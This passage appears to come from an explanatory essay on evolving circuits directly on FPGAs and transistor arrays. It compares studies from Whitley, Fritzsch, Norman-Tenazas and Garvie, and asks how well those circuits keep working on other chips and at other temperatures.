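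Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, attribute the end of this kind of work mainly to the loss of the XC6200. They disagree with a 2018 review by Haddow and Tyrrell, which they say blamed the difficulty of evolving larger circuits and the time needed to test each candidate. Both explanations are probably partly right. A method that took two to three weeks to produce a 32-cell circuit would have struggled to compete with ordinary design even if the chip had stayed on the market.

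The format of one modern FPGA, the small, low-power Lattice iCE40, became public in 2015, when Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser presented their work on it at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. They had reverse-engineered the format to build open-source design software. According to Project IceStorm's documentation, they chose the iCE40 because it has few kinds of parts, arranged very regularly, and a cheap development board was available. Whitley and colleagues did not publish their experiments until 2021, so secret formats were probably not the only obstacle to evolving circuits on newer chips.

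### Evolving an oscillator on the iCE40

Whitley and colleagues used a block of 6 by 16 cells on an iCE40HX1K. That makes 96 cells, close to Thompson's 100. They disabled seven of the eight logic elements in each cell. Fully configuring a cell takes 864 bits, or about 83,000 for the whole block, so they let the search change only a small part of the configuration. The search could choose each cell's logic function and take its inputs from at most two of the eight surrounding cells at a time. The circuits had no clock.

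Whitley and colleagues first checked that evolution worked on this chip, using a very easy task. A microcontroller took 500 voltage readings from the output, and each circuit's score was the average change between consecutive readings. Over 100 generations, a population of 50 circuits evolved much larger swings in voltage. The best score rose in jumps, which they attribute to groups of cells that had no effect until a single new connection linked them to the output.

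The second task was to produce pulses at a set rate, apparently 1 kHz, since they describe the result as a reproduction of a millisecond oscillator that Thompson evolved in 1995. The microcontroller counted how often the output rose through 2 volts in one second, and the fitness was

fitness = 1 / | f − n |

where f is the target frequency and n the count. The best circuit reached a quarter of the maximum score after 70 generations and the maximum five generations later. If the maximum was 1, these scores correspond to errors of 4 Hz and 1 Hz.

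The finished circuit's frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz from the target, so its perfect score must have been partly luck. Such a circuit will occasionally land within 1 Hz of the target during the one-second measurement. On an oscilloscope, the output stayed high most of the time and dipped at irregular intervals, and the microcontroller counted each return to high as a pulse.

### The oscillator on other chips and at other temperatures

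Before moving the evolved circuit to other chips, Whitley and colleagues measured how much the chips differed. They joined the cells of the block by hand into one long ring oscillator and loaded it onto four chips of the same model, in a room at 20 °C and 45 per cent humidity. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, so the fastest chip was about 6 per cent faster than the slowest. At the rate the ring oscillators on the Spartan-6 slowed with heat, a chip would have to warm by more than 60 °C to show a difference that large.

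On two of the three other chips, the evolved oscillator produced no measurable output. On the third it ran at about 30 kHz, give or take 5 kHz, with a stronger signal. If its frequency had simply changed in proportion to gate speed, a 6 per cent difference would have shifted it by about 60 Hz, less than it already varied on its own chip.

The circuit also failed when Whitley and colleagues changed the temperature of its original chip. As they heated the chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, then the output dropped to 0 V. The circuit worked normally again when the chip cooled. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, it produced no output for several minutes and began to work only as the chip approached its usual operating temperature.

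The original tone discriminator also ran faster when hot, possibly because of leaking charge. But leakage that doubles every 10 °C would speed up a circuit only 16-fold over 40 °C of warming, not by several orders of magnitude. It seems more likely that the heated oscillator switched to a different pattern of oscillation. Whitley and colleagues do not report frequencies at intermediate temperatures, which would show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

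These failures look much worse than those of Thompson's discriminator, which lost about 7 per cent of its fitness in a new position, but the two cases differ too much to show that modern chips make evolved circuits more fragile. The discriminator only had to keep its threshold between two tones a factor of ten apart, while the oscillator had to hit one frequency and was unstable even on its own chip. Whitley and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the instability: the smaller structures on modern chips, the short, one-second test, and a fitness formula that rewards removing the last few hertz of error far more than all the improvement before that.

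The sample is also small. The researchers moved one circuit to three chips, and it failed on all three. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on more than about 37 per cent of such chips, but we learn little about other evolved circuits.

The experiment confirms that the original problem also occurs on a much newer FPGA. It doesn't test Thompson's remedy, because every circuit evolved on a single chip at room temperature.

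Whitley and colleagues owned four chips, as many as Thompson and Layzell used in 2000. They mention only one way to use several chips during evolution, dividing the candidates among them to finish sooner, and they say this was impossible. A circuit's score depended on which chip it ran on, so scores from different chips would not have been comparable. Running every candidate on all four chips would have avoided this problem, but it would not have made each generation faster.

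### The tone discriminator evolved again

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan, 2022) repeated the tone experiment at Leipzig University on an iCE40. The researchers mapped the structure of the XC6200 onto the newer chip and evolved a circuit that distinguished the tones, so the task can be solved on a chip with a different design and much smaller components. The paper's abstract mentions no test on a second chip or at another temperature, and no scoring on several chips.

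The same group made the search much faster. Fritzsch and colleagues report more than 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as previous approaches. Whitley and colleagues had needed about 3.5 seconds to load each circuit, which would take ten days for the 250,000 candidates of Thompson's original run. If Fritzsch and colleagues were comparing their system with that loading time, the same number of circuits would take less than two hours to load.

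Part of the improvement came from sending less data. *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022), by the same three researchers, explains that the chip sets its whole configuration memory to zero before it loads a new circuit, so the computer can skip every row that contains only zeros. It can also omit comments, unused memory contents and commands that repeat a current setting. For one evolved circuit, which occupied 6 per cent of the chip's logic, these omissions reduced the file from 135,180 bytes to 27,402. Fritzsch and colleagues calculate that this reduction would save more than 11 hours over 250,000 reconfigurations.

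Because loading is so fast, playing the tones takes up nearly all the time in a tone experiment. At one second each, 250,000 candidates would take about three days. Four iCE40 boards running in parallel could test every candidate on four chips in the same time, and the chips are cheap and easy to buy.

Whitley and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they were also trying to evolve the tone discriminator again. Their open-source software, BitstreamEvolution, has options for evolving pulse oscillators, large voltage swings or a combination of the two. Its instructions recommend a target of 1,000 Hz, populations of 10 to 50 circuits and 50 to 500 generations. The instructions list neither a tone task nor an option to score a circuit on more than one chip.

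### Unclocked circuits on a chip with a secret format

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the company Recurrent Computing evolved unclocked circuits without knowing the configuration format. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a Xilinx Zynq, a chip in which some lookup tables can be rewritten while it is running. A lookup table is a small memory that serves as a logic function by using its inputs to select which stored bit to output. The researchers connected 100 of these rewritable tables at random, left the wiring fixed and evolved only the contents. Each table has five inputs and therefore 32 bits, so the contents of a whole network total 3,200 bits.

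Changing a table took less than a microsecond, and the tests were also very short. In the main experiment, Norman-Tenazas and colleagues reduced images of handwritten digits to 32 bits each and evolved networks to recognise them. A population of 100 networks went through 10,000 generations, or about a million tests, in several hours. Accuracy reached almost 60 per cent, compared with at most about 87 per cent for a conventional neural network given the same 32 bits.

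Another of their tasks is closer to telling tones apart, because the circuit had to remember its past input. It received a stream of bits, each lasting 0.16 microseconds, and had to repeat each one three places later. The best network evolved to do this without error in fewer than 250 generations, and others managed a delay of seven or eight places almost perfectly. The networks had no clock and no ordinary memory for the data. According to Norman-Tenazas and colleagues, they stored the bits in the capacitance and propagation delays of the hardware.

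These networks could therefore have the same weakness as Thompson's discriminator, but Norman-Tenazas and colleagues report no test on a second chip or at another temperature. They did observe that the same network responded slightly differently each time it received the same input, so the successful networks must tolerate some electrical noise. But noise varies from moment to moment, while a second chip would differ from the first in the same way every time, so a network that tolerates noise could still work badly on a second chip.

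The speed of these tests makes it more practical to adapt a circuit to each chip instead of looking for one that works everywhere. At the rate of the digit experiment, 250 generations take minutes, and Thompson's population needed even fewer generations to adapt to a new region. A factory could perhaps run a few minutes of evolution on every chip it sells. The circuit might still fail when the temperature changed in use, unless the device could restart evolution. Stoica's group did this on hardware that had become too hot for its original circuit, and recovered a working one.

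### Scoring a circuit in two halves of a transistor array

Garvie, Flascher and colleagues tested Thompson's remedy again in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), on a chip made of transistors instead of logic cells. Their group at the University of Sussex included Thompson and Phil Husbands. They used a field-programmable transistor array built at Heidelberg University, with 16 by 16 cells that each act as a transistor. The configuration sets the connections between the transistors and each transistor's width and length, which determine how much current it passes.

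The circuits had to steer a small wheeled robot around obstacles. Each candidate ran on the real chip, which received signals from six simulated distance sensors and sent back voltages for two simulated motors. Circuits scored higher when the robot moved fast, went straight and stayed away from obstacles.

Garvie and colleagues first confined the search to the top half of the array. After about 300 generations they had a controller that drove the robot outwards in a spiral and then in laps of the arena. When they loaded the same controller into the bottom half, with inputs and outputs on the matching pins, the robot spun on the spot. They repeated the experiment ten times, and each time the controller worked in the top half and failed in the bottom half.

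They then changed only the scoring. Each candidate had several trials, and for each trial the program randomly put the circuit in the top or bottom half. After about 500 generations, a controller emerged that behaved the same in both halves. All ten runs with this scoring produced controllers that worked in either half.

This is the clearest evidence so far that scoring in several places causes the success, because it includes the comparison that the tone experiments lacked. If the scoring had no effect, the chance that all ten successes would fall in the group scored in several places and all ten failures in the other would be about one in 185,000. Ten successes in ten runs also give 95 per cent confidence that the method works at least 74 per cent of the time on this task.

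The way Garvie and colleagues combined the trials also favoured circuits that worked in both halves. They ranked a candidate's N trials from best to worst and calculated

F = 2 / (N(N + 1)) × sum of i × f(i)

where f(i) is the score of the trial in position i. In most of their robot experiments N was 6, so the worst trial counted for 29 per cent of the total and the best for 5 per cent. Suppose a specialist scores 1 in three trials in the top half and 0 in three trials in the bottom half. Its mean is 0.5, but its F is only 0.29, so it would lose to a circuit that scores 0.3 in every trial. Unlike the minimum, F still rises when a circuit improves in any one trial.

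The extra search was modest. The number of generations rose by two thirds, from 300 to 500, and each candidate took no longer to test because the trials were divided between the two halves. This increase is only a rough figure, because run lengths varied a great deal. Two other sets of ten obstacle-avoidance runs, in which circuits could use the whole array, averaged 261 and 617 generations, although Garvie and colleagues had changed nothing that should have made the second set slower.

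They suggest that transistor arrays may be particularly good at producing circuits that generalise. The task may also have helped, because a robot that turns slightly too sharply gets new sensor readings and can correct its course, whereas a tone discriminator gets no feedback when its threshold moves. Still, the halves differed enough to disable all ten controllers evolved in only one of them.

Garvie and colleagues had a similar problem in another experiment, which evolved circuits to distinguish the spoken words "charge" and "move". Some circuits did better the more often the program tested them, most likely because electric charge was building up on the chip. These circuits spread through the population until a new variant discharged the chip, and the whole population's fitness suddenly dropped. They solved this by loading random configurations between tests, so that no circuit could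 benefit from the charge left by earlier ones. Every solution they found afterwards kept its score in long tests.

### Two halves of one chip compared with two chips

Garvie and colleagues write that their result strongly suggests the method would also work across chips, but they had only one chip and could not check. They also tested the finished controllers only in the two halves of the array used for evolution, so no part of the array served as a held-out condition. A circuit small enough for a quarter of the array could have been evolved in two quarters and then tested in the other two. This would still have been an easier test than a second chip, because two areas of one chip have so much in common.

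The four iCE40 oscillators give a rough idea of how much variation an experimenter misses by using only one chip. Each ring apparently ran through all 96 cells, so its frequency reflected their average delay. If the delays differed only at random from cell to cell, the differences would mostly cancel out, and the averages would vary about a tenth as much as the individual delays (1/√96). The four frequencies have a standard deviation of about 2.4 per cent, so the individual delays would need one of about 24 per cent to produce it by chance, which seems far too large for neighbouring cells of one design.

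Most of the variation between those chips therefore probably came from something that affected each whole chip, such as its manufacture or the supply voltage on its board. Moving a circuit from one half of a chip to the other barely changes either. Garvie and colleagues' controllers had to cope with local differences between transistors, but the search never tested them on a chip where every transistor was slightly faster or slower.
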